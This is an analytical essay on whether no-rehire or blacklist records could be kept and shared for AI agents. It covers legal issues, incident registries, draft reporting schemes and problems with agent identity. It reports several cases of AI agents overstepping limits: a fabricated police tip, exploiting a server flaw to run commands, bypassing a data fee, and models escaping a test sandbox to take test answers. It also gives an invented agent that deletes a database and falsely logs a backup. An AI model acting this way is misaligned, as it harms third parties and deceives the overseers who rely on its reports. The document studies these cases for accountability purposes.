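# Shared no-rehire records for misbehaving AI systems and the law on blacklists

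## What would a no-rehire record for an AI system be?

A no-rehire record is an employer's note that it removed a worker for misconduct and should not rehire them. Employers have kept such records for decades, mostly in private, and the law limits how far they may pool them. Companies now also give work to AI systems, some of which can delete files, send messages and fill in forms without a person approving each step. A company that stops using one of these systems after something has gone badly wrong has much the same reason as an employer to record why, and perhaps to tell others. It is less clear whether the company may tell them, and in what form. Legislators wrote the rules on blacklists to deal with records about people, not AI systems, but the people and companies that develop and sell an AI system can lose business because of an entry about it.

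### Records about people

In March 2025, for example, Business Insider reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had marked some former employees as barred from coming back. According to Fortune, one engineer applied for 20 jobs there and heard nothing from hiring managers before learning that their status was "ineligible for hire". Former employees and managers described two labels, "non-regrettable attrition" and "do not hire", either of which makes it harder for a manager to consider the person. Some of those barred had good performance records. Meta disputed part of this. Its spokesperson said that the company looks at why someone left (a policy violation, poor performance, a resignation) and their latest rating, and that a manager cannot tag anyone without support.

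The record consists of a status and the reason for it, which can be shared separately. Morse (2025), in *Meta reportedly keeps ‘do not hire’ lists*, reports advice from Rebecca Trotsky, an executive at a personnel-software company. She said companies should document the reason for every name and keep the file within the human resources department, because otherwise managers may start their own lists without clear or consistent grounds. Dan Kaplan, a recruiter also interviewed by Morse, warned against adding everyone from a round of layoffs, since a company may badly want some of them back within a year. A list that mixes misconduct with ordinary departures is also a poor guide to misconduct.

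Nobody seems to know how common these lists are. Morse calls them relatively rare, while the experts in Fortune's other article think they are spreading, especially in technology. Some of that article's evidence is Reddit comments, and Google flatly denied keeping a list. The lists are hard to count because employers almost never tell the people affected, who may have to infer that they are listed from a run of unexplained rejections.

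Meta's list is private, and only Meta writes it and acts on it. An engineer whom Meta refuses can still apply to other firms, which won't know about the label unless someone mentions it. But employers can also pool their entries and check applicants against them, as British construction firms did with the secret blacklist exposed in 2009. One firm's judgment can then keep a worker out of a whole trade, and the firms that refuse the worker usually haven't seen the conduct themselves. A public register goes further because anyone can read it. Professional regulators keep such registers, which let a patient find out whether a doctor has lost the right to practise and let the doctor read the entry and dispute it.

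### What there is to remove

A no-rehire record for a human worker is clearly about that person, but one for an AI system could be about the model, the agent, the developer or the deployer. A model is a trained network, identified by its weights, which are the numbers set during training. On its own, a model only produces outputs, such as text. An agent is a model combined with instructions, tools, memory and permissions so that it can act, for example by operating a web browser or changing a database. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the company or person who puts an agent to work, often a different firm that rents the model from the developer.

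Any number of agents can use the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast language model, separately assesses the model's safety when it works autonomously in "agentic" roles. Haiku can do different damage when clicking through a website than when answering a question in a chat window, even though its weights are the same.

"Removal" is just as vague, and an entry that reads "removed for misconduct" could refer to several different actions. A customer can revoke an agent's access by cancelling the passwords and tokens it uses to reach data, while the agent keeps working for everyone else. A deployer can shut the agent down, then build another on the same model the next day. Only the developer can withdraw the model from sale, but if it ever offered the weights for download, the copies people saved will remain. The developer can also retrain the model,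 after which a model with the same name may behave differently.

### The Philadelphia tip

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone matching the description near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of a perpetrator, and the model had no information about the case. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms, according to the company's account in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false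 tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it on September 28 and, according to the police, told the department on October 7. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that a note in Anthropic's report gives October 8 instead; the two sides met that day. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By the police date, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72. No scheme for sharing records could have shortened those 72 days, because there was nothing yet to share. The police could not have written the first entry either, because the model had left the name and contact fields empty, and an anonymous message in a spam folder gives little hint that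 software wrote it.

The tip was one of several cases that the company made public on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, bypassing a token or fee that protected data, and using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a browsing tool. In one case, which Bot Mutiny describes, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the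 fee.

Another university with a similar server would want to know about the first of these, and a state agency with a similar dashboard would want to know about the second. Anthropic's disclosure gives them fairly little information. The company withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. It was also the only party to give an account of what happened. Bot Mutiny quotes a statement by Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, who welcomed the disclosure but said it underlined the need for credible third-party verification.

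Errors also enter an account when others retell it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), an agency story, lists the White House among the organisations "impacted". Anthropic wrote only that it had briefed the White House. A shared record based on the news story would have listed a victim that Anthropic never reported.

Anthropic considers that all these cases had minimal real-world impact and rates them well below the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It thinks that Claude was probably just producing example content when it submitted the tip and was not trying to mislead anyone, though it adds that its view may change. The police emphasize that an AI system presented fabricated information as if it came from a person who knew something about a homicide. Both descriptions fit the same form submission, and a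 bare label like Meta's would leave out both.

Anthropic shut down the agent, an automated testing process, and added a validation step for future tests, the Straits Times reported. It also took away a permission, cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company was also changing how it trains its models. None of these steps withdrew Claude Haiku 4.5, so an entry reading "Claude Haiku 4.5, removed for misconduct" would have been misleading. Keeping the model seems reasonable, given that a gap in the instructions was part of the problem.

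### An invented case, field by field

In Philadelphia the developer was also the deployer, and it found the problem itself. The situation is more awkward when a customer finds the problem and the system comes from two other firms, as in the following invented case.

Mia Pellow and Jonas Dray run a two-person company, Pellow & Dray, that offers an agent called Stockhand to small wholesalers. Stockhand runs on Tessamine 2, a model that Pellow & Dray rent from a large developer, Tessamine Labs. One of their customers, Wexcombe Tiles, asks the agent to merge duplicate entries in its customer database. The agent deletes the database. It then writes lines into its log reporting a successful merge and a fresh backup, and there is no backup. Wexcombe's office manager notices the next morning, gets the true sequence of events from the hosting company's server log, cancels the agent's access and ends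 the contract. Wexcombe would now like to warn other wholesalers. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What or whom it names |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Tessamine 2, January version | Model; through the brand, its developer |
| Developer | Tessamine Labs | Company |
| Agent | Stockhand 1.4, with permission to change the database | Agent |
| Deployer | Pellow & Dray | Company; through its name, two people |
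| Set up by | Jonas Dray | Person |
| Task | Merge duplicates, on the office manager's instruction | Agent; person |
| Event | On March 3 the agent deleted the customer database | Agent |
| Aftermath | The agent logged a merge and a backup that never took place | Agent |
| Evidence | Server log and agent's log, with some customers' names in them | Agent; people |
| Harm | Wexcombe lost nine days of customer data | Company |
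| Removal | Wexcombe revoked access on March 4 and ended the contract | Agent; company |
| Reply | Blank: nobody has yet asked Pellow & Dray or Tessamine Labs | Companies |
| Reported by | Wexcombe Tiles, through its office manager | Company; person |
| Recommendation | Do not use again | Unclear |

Five of the fourteen fields point to living people, although the record is meant to be about software. Wexcombe could drop some of them without losing much. Other wholesalers don't need to know that Dray set the agent up, and someone could black out the customers' names in the logs. The deployer's name is harder to drop. Without it, a reader may not be able to tell which product the warning concerns, and even if Wexcombe left it out, a web search for "Stockhand" would presumably lead to Pellow and Dray.

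The aftermath field should say that the agent's entries do not match what happened on the server, which is what the two logs establish. Wexcombe's owner will be tempted to write that the agent lied to cover its tracks, but the record does not need to settle whether anything like concealment lay behind the entries. That is a much harder question, and Anthropic left the same one open about the Philadelphia tip.

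The last line, "Do not use again," might refer to Stockhand 1.4, to every version of Stockhand, to anything built on Tessamine 2, or to anything that Pellow & Dray sell. If it covers only Stockhand 1.4, the two owners lose one release, which they can replace, but if it covers everything they sell, they may lose their business. A warning about Tessamine 2 would also affect every other company that rents the model, including many whose agents have never deleted anything.

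### Two ways to share it

Suppose forty wholesalers agree to pool records like Wexcombe's. They could set up an exclusion list, a shared set of no-rehire records that members are expected to act on by refusing any listed system. Once Stockhand is on the list, the other thirty-nine refuse to use it. The list works even though most of them will never read the evidence field.

Or they could set up a findings exchange, a shared set of incident reports that leaves each member to decide what to do. Wexcombe files the first thirteen fields and leaves out the recommendation. One wholesaler reads the report and drops Stockhand. Another keeps it but removes its permission to delete, and a third, which only ever let the agent read its data, changes nothing. A findings exchange resembles existing incident registries, which are databases of events in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Members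 have more work to do, because they have to read the reports and understand their own systems well enough to judge whether the same thing could happen to them. A two-person firm may not be able to do that, so a plain yes or no has advantages for it.

Most of the legal questions about shared records depend on whether the members have set up an exchange or an exclusion list, whatever they call it. An exchange might add a severity score to each report for convenience. If the members then agree to have their purchasing software reject any system that scores above seven out of ten, they are running an exclusion list, even though the words "do not use again" appear nowhere in it. If each member picks its own threshold or ignores the score, it is still an exchange. In a doubtful case, it would help to know what happens to a wholesaler that reads the report on Stockhand and hires it anyway.

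## What is already recorded and shared about AI misconduct?

None of the main schemes for sharing reports of AI misconduct would penalise a wholesaler for hiring Stockhand after reading about it. These schemes include public databases of incidents, a draft scheme for pooling reports of security failures, a private agreement among six large companies, and two open projects through which people can rate or report an agent. Some would reject Wexcombe Tiles's record, and others would accept only part of it.

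### Public registries

The AI Incident Database, one of the older incident registries, groups public reports about harm from AI systems into one record per event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that clusters news articles about the same event and labels each cluster by harm, severity, place and the people affected. It also covers hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. Anyone can read both, and readers aren't expected to stop using the systems listed. A monitor that relies on news could also pick up a mistaken story, like the one about the White House.

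Both also leave out much of what a company would need to know before hiring an agent. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compared the main registries and found that none consistently required the facts that explain how an agent went wrong, such as what tools it could use, how independently it was working, what triggered the event and whether a safeguard worked. The paper's own registry, from September 2026, has a field for each, though "unknown" is an accepted entry.

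To build it, they searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, legal records, press reports and the older registries, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Each has a number that they will never reassign. AIR-2025-0061, for example, covers a coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A record of Stockhand's deletion would fit in the same registry. But each number identifies an event, not an agent, so if the same agent deleted another database next year, the new record would get an unrelated number, and a reader would have to connect the two through the names in them.

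An event can enter the registry only if Kumar and colleagues could fetch a web page about it and quote a passage verbatim that establishes what happened. They set aside 52 leads that failed this test. Passing it shows only that somebody made a claim, and Kumar and colleagues say they did not reproduce the events. Wexcombe's server log would not get Stockhand into the registry while the log was stored only on the hosting company's machine, but a public post by Wexcombe quoting it might, even if Pellow & Dray disputed the post. Kumar and colleagues plan a correction process independent of their employer, which sells agent-security products, but it was not yet running when they froze the data.

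The registry also classifies events by who acted. The agent acted in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, a person acted on a system's output in 36, and the source had merely drawn out a response in two. Kumar and colleagues mark 113 records as debatable on this point, including 65 of the 380. That share is worrying for a no-rehire record, because an entry might blame an agent for something its user did, and who acted is what matters most to the company selling the agent.

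Of the records, 336 concern a generative system (one that produces text or code, unlike, say, a self-driving car) in which the agent itself acted. In 81 of them, or 24%, a real party suffered harm. That share depends heavily on how much researchers publish, and Kumar and colleagues explain at length why it doesn't measure how often agents cause harm or how dangerous they are. They sort the records by how each event came to light. In 242 of the 336, researchers had reported a flaw or demonstrated an attack, and only three of those involved a real victim. The other 94 were attacks in the wild or failures with no attacker, and 78 of them did harm. If the researchers had published nothing, the share would have been 83%, even though the same agents would have done almost the same harm. A single security website supplies 75 of the 336 records, none with a real victim.

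The registry also doesn't record how many tasks agents carried out, so it can't be used to calculate failure rates. If one vendor's agent has ten records from a million tasks and another's has two from a thousand, the second fails 200 times as often despite having fewer records. Vendors that disclose their problems also become more visible than those that don't. Kumar and colleagues therefore say that the registry cannot support vendor rankings or risk scores, which rules out the most obvious way of turning it into an exclusion list.

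The records closest to misconduct at work are probably the 38 in which a generative agent acted without an attacker triggering it. In 34 of them, the agent did real harm. These records show that agents sometimes cause damage unprompted, but they are weak evidence for judging any particular product. They would also give little help to a wholesaler deciding whether to keep Stockhand but remove its permission to delete, because the field for an agent's tool access is marked "unknown" in all 487 records.

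### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Public registries can only collect what somebody has already published. Companies keep much of the remaining information to themselves, and the proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is an attempt to collect it.

The proposal followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In mid-July 2026 the company detected an intruder in part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, and found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and used stolen credentials and previously unknown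 software flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face's servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). A full record would need information from both companies, because Hugging Face could see what the intruder had reached, while OpenAI was better placed to know what its models had been trying to do.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which the chip maker Nvidia launched on July 27, published a draft of SAFE for public comment on August 4. Hugging Face, Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat helped write it. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report when an AI system gets into a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no right to. They would also report certain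 near misses. These rules would apply regardless of intent, so a company would have to report that its agent attacked a real server even if everyone believed the server was a simulation.

Claude Mythos Preview's commands on the university server would clearly qualify. The false tip in Philadelphia is a doubtful case, since the police had put the form there for anyone to fill in. Stockhand's deletion seems to fall outside the list, because the agent had permission to change the database, leaked nothing and attacked nobody. The drafters were evidently thinking of break-ins, but a small wholesaler may have more to fear from an agent that ruins data it is allowed to change.

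A member with a reportable event would tell the affected organisation as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days. The member would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, when appropriate, and provide an update on repairs within 90 days. Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data, and quotes a qualification that the 30-day report is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". A cautious legal department could probably find such a constraint in most incidents, so the confidential report may matter more than the public one.

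Members would have to preserve far better evidence than the public registries contain, including prompts, traces of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) also lists the versions of the model and its safeguards, any human approvals and a complete timeline. Reviewers would also ask whether a cloud or tool provider had undermined a safeguard the member relied on. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the harness, the software around a model that can see everything the agent does, works like an aircraft's flight recorder. An investigator could often use such records to tell whether the model, the deployer's settings or somebody else's service was at fault, which a product name on a list doesn't show.

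Existing channels for reporting software flaws don't handle AI misconduct well. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs points out that when a model finds and uses access it should not have reached, there is no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish. Krell also thinks near misses would be the most valuable reports, because nobody publishes an agent's failed attempt to cross a boundary.

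The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the group's purpose as shared learning, without a focus on blame or enforcement. The Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, wants a neutral body to run the exchange so that no single vendor controls the findings. Members would receive advice about safeguards that doesn't single out products to avoid. For an agent that has reached real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking outgoing network connections by default, listing the permitted targets and stopping the agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain.

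SAFE might also publish machine-readable policies and detection rules, which a member's software could apply without anyone reading the underlying report. The published examples all concern safeguards, but a rule that blocked Stockhand by name could use much the same format. If members had to install that rule, SAFE would be distributing an exclusion list.

Companies that report have no safe harbour. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a newsletter item, quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs a company had kept for SAFE. SAFE is modelled on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which removes identities before reports enter its database and offers reporters some immunity from penalties. Julien Soriano, another Nvidia executive, told Axios that there had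 been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. But in August OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance, and two of them had just disclosed the sort of incident that SAFE would cover. The other companies' willingness to join is weak evidence of what those two would do.

SAFE was still a draft in September, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed it as a request for comments. THE Journal reports that the Linux Foundation took over the alliance's governance on September 2. The change may reassure companies that do not want Nvidia in charge, but it gives them no legal protection.

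### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The three absent companies already share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about serious risks, and they have piloted it among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Wexcombe could not file or read reports under this agreement. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements in its members' safety and security, but it gives no examples.

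The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief from May 2026, sets out three categories of information that members may share:

- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as ways of getting round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them, and the people behind those attempts;
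- capabilities of concern, which could cause large-scale harm to society, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or a model's autonomy.

A report that a model had broken into a server during a test could fit the first category or the third. A report about a deleted customer database probably would not qualify, unless it revealed a wider weakness. The Forum distinguishes this voluntary exchange from the formal incident reports that some laws require companies to send to an authority.

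The agreement also limits how members may use the information they receive. The nine permitted uses are threat detection, safe model development, incident response, model evaluations, safeguards, safety research, safety guidance, monitoring systems and vulnerability assessments. None of these mentions buying, selling or deploying another company's model. This could matter because Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services.

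Suppose a member learns through the Forum that a rival's model, which it uses in its own offices, tends to run commands on servers it should leave alone. If the member removed the model, it could make a decent case under vulnerability assessments, which cover finding and fixing weaknesses in an organisation's own systems. An internal rule against using the model could fall under safety guidance, which includes internal policies directly related to AI safety and security. The member would have a much harder case if it dropped the model from its cloud service and steered customers to its own, because the list is for safety and security and the member would be gaining sales. A promise by all six members to drop the model fits nothing on the list.

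The Forum's findings exchange has tighter rules than the one the forty wholesalers might set up, because a member may act on a report only for a permitted purpose. The Forum says it designed the arrangement to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Letting members freely refuse a competitor's products would be hard to reconcile with the antitrust aim.

### Ratings and a blocklist

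A few projects keep records on agents instead of events, which makes them more like employers' no-rehire records. ERC-8004 is a draft standard for Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared public ledger that no single company controls). An agent's owner would register the agent, get a number for it and publish a file describing what it does and how to reach it. Customers could then rate the agent in a reputation registry.

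Under Ethereum's draft, which contains a sample record from September 2025, an agent's owner or operator is expected to sign an authorisation when the agent accepts a job, so that the customer can leave feedback. The feedback must include a score from 0 to 100 and can include tags and a link to a file of details. The customer can revoke it later, and anyone can attach a response, such as evidence of a refund. The scores are public, and other programs can read them. The draft does not call for refusing badly rated agents, but a company could write a program that rejects every agent with an average score below 60.

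Wexcombe could give Stockhand a 3 if Pellow & Dray had signed the authorisation. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police could not have scored anything under this version, because neither had hired an agent, so no owner had authorised them to comment. Outsiders can only respond to feedback that a customer has already left. This is a serious gap in a registry of misconduct, since the people an agent harms are often not its customers.

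The draft also warns that someone could create many false customers to inflate an agent's reputation. The authorisation step only partly prevents this. It probably does more to stop malicious low scores than invented high ones, because an owner can authorise its own false customers, while a rival must hire the agent before it can complain. If so, a high average score is weaker evidence than a low one. The draft leaves it to other services to judge which reviewers to trust.

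KYA ("Know Your Agent") includes something much more like a blacklist. Onyekwere's *I built an abuse database for AI agents. It's free and open* describes a service where anyone can report an agent by name, giving a reason and a line of evidence, such as that the agent read a particular system file. Anyone can also look up an agent and see the number of reports, their severity, the reasons and a recommendation such as "CAUTION" or "BLOCK". An accompanying program for servers that offer tools to agents can check an agent's name before every tool use and block the agent automatically.

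In Onyekwere's sample result, an agent with two reports gets the "CAUTION" label, and in the sample settings the program blocks agents at that level, so two short reports would apparently be enough to shut an agent out of a server. The sample report has no place for the reporter's name, the agent's version or the deployer's account of what happened. Two competitors of Pellow & Dray could file reports against Stockhand in a few minutes, and a server owner would have little information for deciding whether to believe them.

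KYA is close to an exclusion list, because its recommendation comes with so few facts that most users will presumably either follow it or ignore the service. It isn't quite one, because each server owner still chooses whether to switch on blocking and at what level. The database was empty when Onyekwere announced it. KYA is better evidence of how easily one person can set up such a list than of how the industry behaves.

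The table compares the schemes, including the two that are still drafts.

| Scheme | Who reports | What an entry names | Who can read it | Does it expect anyone to exclude the system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Compilers, from public reports | An event and its harm | Anyone | No |
| OECD monitor | The OECD, from clustered news | An incident or hazard, with its harm, severity and place | Anyone | No |
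| Agent Incident Registry | Kumar and colleagues, from public sources | An event, with the vendor, who acted and the outcome | Anyone | No; its compilers reject vendor rankings |
| SAFE (draft) | Member organisations | An incident or near miss, with the model, tools and permissions involved | SAFE and affected organisations; the public sees a later report | No; members get advice on safeguards |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large AI companies | A weakness, threat or capability of concern | The same six companies | No; the permitted uses do not mention it |
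| ERC-8004 reputation registry (draft) | Customers with the agent owner's authorisation | An agent, by number, with a score | Anyone | No, but a program can reject low scores |
| KYA abuse database | Anyone | An agent, by name | Anyone | It recommends caution or blocking; each server owner decides |

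## Can a record follow an AI system, and does it predict behaviour?

A no-rehire record helps a later reader only if the reader can tell which system it concerns and that system will probably behave as it did before. Employers can usually assume both about a human worker, because an engineer whom Meta has barred is still the same person at the next interview, with much the same habits. An AI system's name and the software behind it can change separately, and either change may take only a few minutes.

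### Renaming, retraining and copying

Suppose the other wholesalers have read Wexcombe's record about the deleted database, and Pellow & Dray want to keep selling Stockhand. The easiest step is to rename it. If they call it Shelfmate, a wholesaler who looks up the new name finds nothing, although the agent is the same. They could instead keep the name and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent receives before every task, so that the agent has to ask before deleting anything. A wholesaler would then find the record, but the record would describe an agent that may no longer make that mistake.

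Tessamine Labs can change the underlying model, for example by fine-tuning Tessamine 2, which alters its weights through further training on selected examples. If the weights leak, anyone who has them can run an exact copy under another name. A rival without the weights could distil the model by training a new one on its outputs. The new model might behave like the original in some ways while sharing none of its weights.

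As a partial remedy, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and others, 2024) proposed giving AI systems lasting identifiers. According to *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026), an identifier would come with safety certificates, the deployer's identity and a history of incidents, and would work rather like an aircraft's tail number. Hu and colleagues doubt the comparison because an airframe stays the same between flights and anyone who modifies it must have it recertified, whereas a company can change an agent's parts without leaving a visible trace.

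Existing agent registries mostly check who published an entry. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five of them. The MCP Registry, which lists servers that offer tools to agents, requires publishers to prove that they control a GitHub account and, for some names, a web domain. Under A2A, a protocol that lets agents work together, each agent's provider writes a "card" describing the agent's skills. A wholesaler could learn from either that the same company is still responsible for a product, but not which model the company is currently running.

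A hash of the weights would be more exact. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. Another of the five registries, the AGNTCY Agent Directory Service, names its records by their hashes, so if someone alters a record, its hash changes and users have to check it again. Those records are descriptions of agents, but the same method works on any file, including a file of weights. A matching hash would prove that a model with a new name is a copy of the listed one, but even brief fine-tuning changes the hash, so a mismatch would prove very little. Wexcombe couldn't calculate the hash anyway, because only Tessamine Labs has the weights.

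A provenance test estimates whether one model derives from another. It might give both models the same prompts and measure whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. This could link a fine-tuned model to its parent without access to the weights, but the result is a probability, and errors add up when a whole market is screened. Suppose that a hypothetical test recognises 90% of derived models and wrongly links 2% of unrelated ones. If a wholesaler used it to screen 1,000 products, ten of which derived from the listed model, it would flag nine of those ten and about 20 of the other 990. Roughly two-thirds of the flagged products would therefore be unrelated to the listed model. A member of a findings exchange could investigate each of the 29, but an exclusion list that applied the flags automatically would mostly exclude the wrong companies.

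| Change | Registered name | Hash of the weights | Provenance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sells an exact copy of the model under another name | No match | Match | Match |
| The developer fine-tunes the model and keeps its name | Match | No match | Probably a match |
| A rival distils the model | No match | No match | Uncertain |
| The deployer renames the agent | No match | Match | Match |
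| The deployer rewrites the system prompt | Match | Match | Probably a match |

The last row is the most troublesome because a new system prompt can alter an agent's behaviour a great deal, yet all three methods would show no important change.

### Eight conditions for a reputation

Hu and colleagues think that better labels would not solve the problem. A reputation, in their account, informs strangers and also punishes misconduct, and they draw on biology, game theory and economics for eight conditions that it needs in order to do both:

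- Persistent identity: the party that earned the rating is still the one that carries it.
- Behavioural continuity: past behaviour predicts future behaviour.
- Repeated dealings: the same parties meet again.
- Memory: both the rated party and the community remember what happened.
- Observability: others can see the behaviour or get reliable reports of it.
- Sensitivity to sanctions: a bad reputation hurts the party that has it.
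- Costly identity: starting again under a new name is expensive.
- Social learning: others see the consequences and adjust their own conduct.

People roughly meet these conditions because each person has one body that lasts, can suffer and is hard to replace. An agent is made of parts that its deployer can swap. The way it behaves depends on its prompt, its memory is stored in files that others can edit, and anyone who has the parts can copy it.

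Hu and colleagues derive four failures from this. First, nobody can reliably identify the agent. A deployer can replace the model behind a well-rated name, discard a bad name and start a fresh one, or clone a trusted agent and modify the clone. ERC-8004, the draft Ethereum standard for rating agents, ties a reputation to a wallet address, so an owner could replace everything behind the address and keep the scores. Second, prediction fails because developers update their models without notice and some models behave differently under test. Third, scores lose credibility because an agent could complete thousands of trivial jobs in a few hours, earn an excellent rating and exploit it in one valuable job. Fourth, punishment doesn't reform the agent. Its weights stay fixed while it works, so a reprimand lasts only as long as it remains in the agent's context or files.

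According to one cited result, cooperation based on reputation requires q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing someone's reputation, c is the cost of helping them and b is the benefit they get. If help costs 1 and is worth 4, people need to know the reputation of more than a quarter of those they deal with. Renaming lowers q. If nine in ten badly behaved agents came back under new names, the forty wholesalers would recognise only one in ten of them. Another result is that a market where new names are free must either treat every newcomer harshly or let wrongdoers return unpunished. Harsh treatment would affect firms like Pellow & Dray when they launch their first product.

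The argument is strong for an agent that nobody is responsible for, but weaker for Stockhand. Several of the eight conditions concern whether the agent itself minds a sanction or learns from it. Wexcombe's record doesn't depend on that, because Pellow and Dray mind the sanction, remember what happened and can rebuild the agent. Hu and colleagues reply that holding the human responsible works only at Level 1, where a service has an identifiable operator. At Level 2, a long chain of delegation leaves someone taking the blame for things they barely control, and at Level 3 there is no person at all. They expect agents to move towards the higher levels. They may be right, but a product with a known seller is still at Level 1, so their conclusion that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents is too strong for much of what a wholesaler would buy.

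They would rely on constraints set in advance. Cryptography would tie an agent's identity to its full configuration, so any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset its reputation. Software would monitor the agent as it worked and restrict or stop it if its actions strayed from its declared purpose. A block on the delete command would have saved Wexcombe's database, regardless of Stockhand's history.

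Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how much an agent must change before its record resets. If every prompt edit resets the record, a deployer that edits its prompt each morning never builds one up. But a record that resets only with new weights would miss a prompt edit that made the agent dangerous. Setting constraints also requires knowing what to forbid. The instructions behind the Philadelphia tip, for example, did not forbid submitting forms. A findings exchange is still needed alongside constraints, because people often learn which constraint was missing by reading a record of what went wrong.

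### Thin identity, thick identity and the A-corp

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with an imagined case set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain the name "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

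They distinguish two kinds of identity that an investigator might want to establish. Thin identity connects an AI system's action to a responsible human. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty reaches whatever made the decision. They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either of them misbehaves, and if Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. With AI systems, it is hard even to tell how many separate actors there are. Systems work in swarms, cooperate across companies, change piece by piece, appear and vanish quickly, and copy themselves. Outsiders can only infer their goals from behaviour.

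Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. If lawmakers recognised it, it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. It would have a unique number, and its owners would have to disclose who they are. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried the A-corp's secure digital certificate. The owner would give the certificate to a managing AI system, which could pass narrower permissions to others.

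If Stockhand had deleted the database under such a certificate, the A-corp could not have blamed a subordinate program for exceeding its authority, because the subordinate would not legally exist. Wexcombe could have filed its record under the A-corp's number, and the record would still apply after a change of product name, prompt or model.

This solves the thin problem fairly well where people use A-corps. An owner might close one A-corp and open another, but a reader could connect the two through the ownership register. Limited liability is a bigger worry. Arbel and colleagues favour it by default, so owners would normally risk only what they had put in. An owner who put very little into each A-corp could treat them as disposable, although Arbel and colleagues point out that existing law already exposes owners to further liability in some cases.

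The thick problem is harder, and they answer it with a prediction. AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, they reason, so a managing system would guard its A-corp's resources and share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that delegated carelessly would go broke, and the survivors would act as coherent units and take precautions to avoid damages. This could happen, but only after competition has had time to eliminate the careless A-corps, and a wholesaler who looks up a six-month-old A-corp can't assume that it has. An A-corp could also replace its model overnight. It would then behave differently under the same record, like a restaurant that keeps its licence number when it changes its cook.

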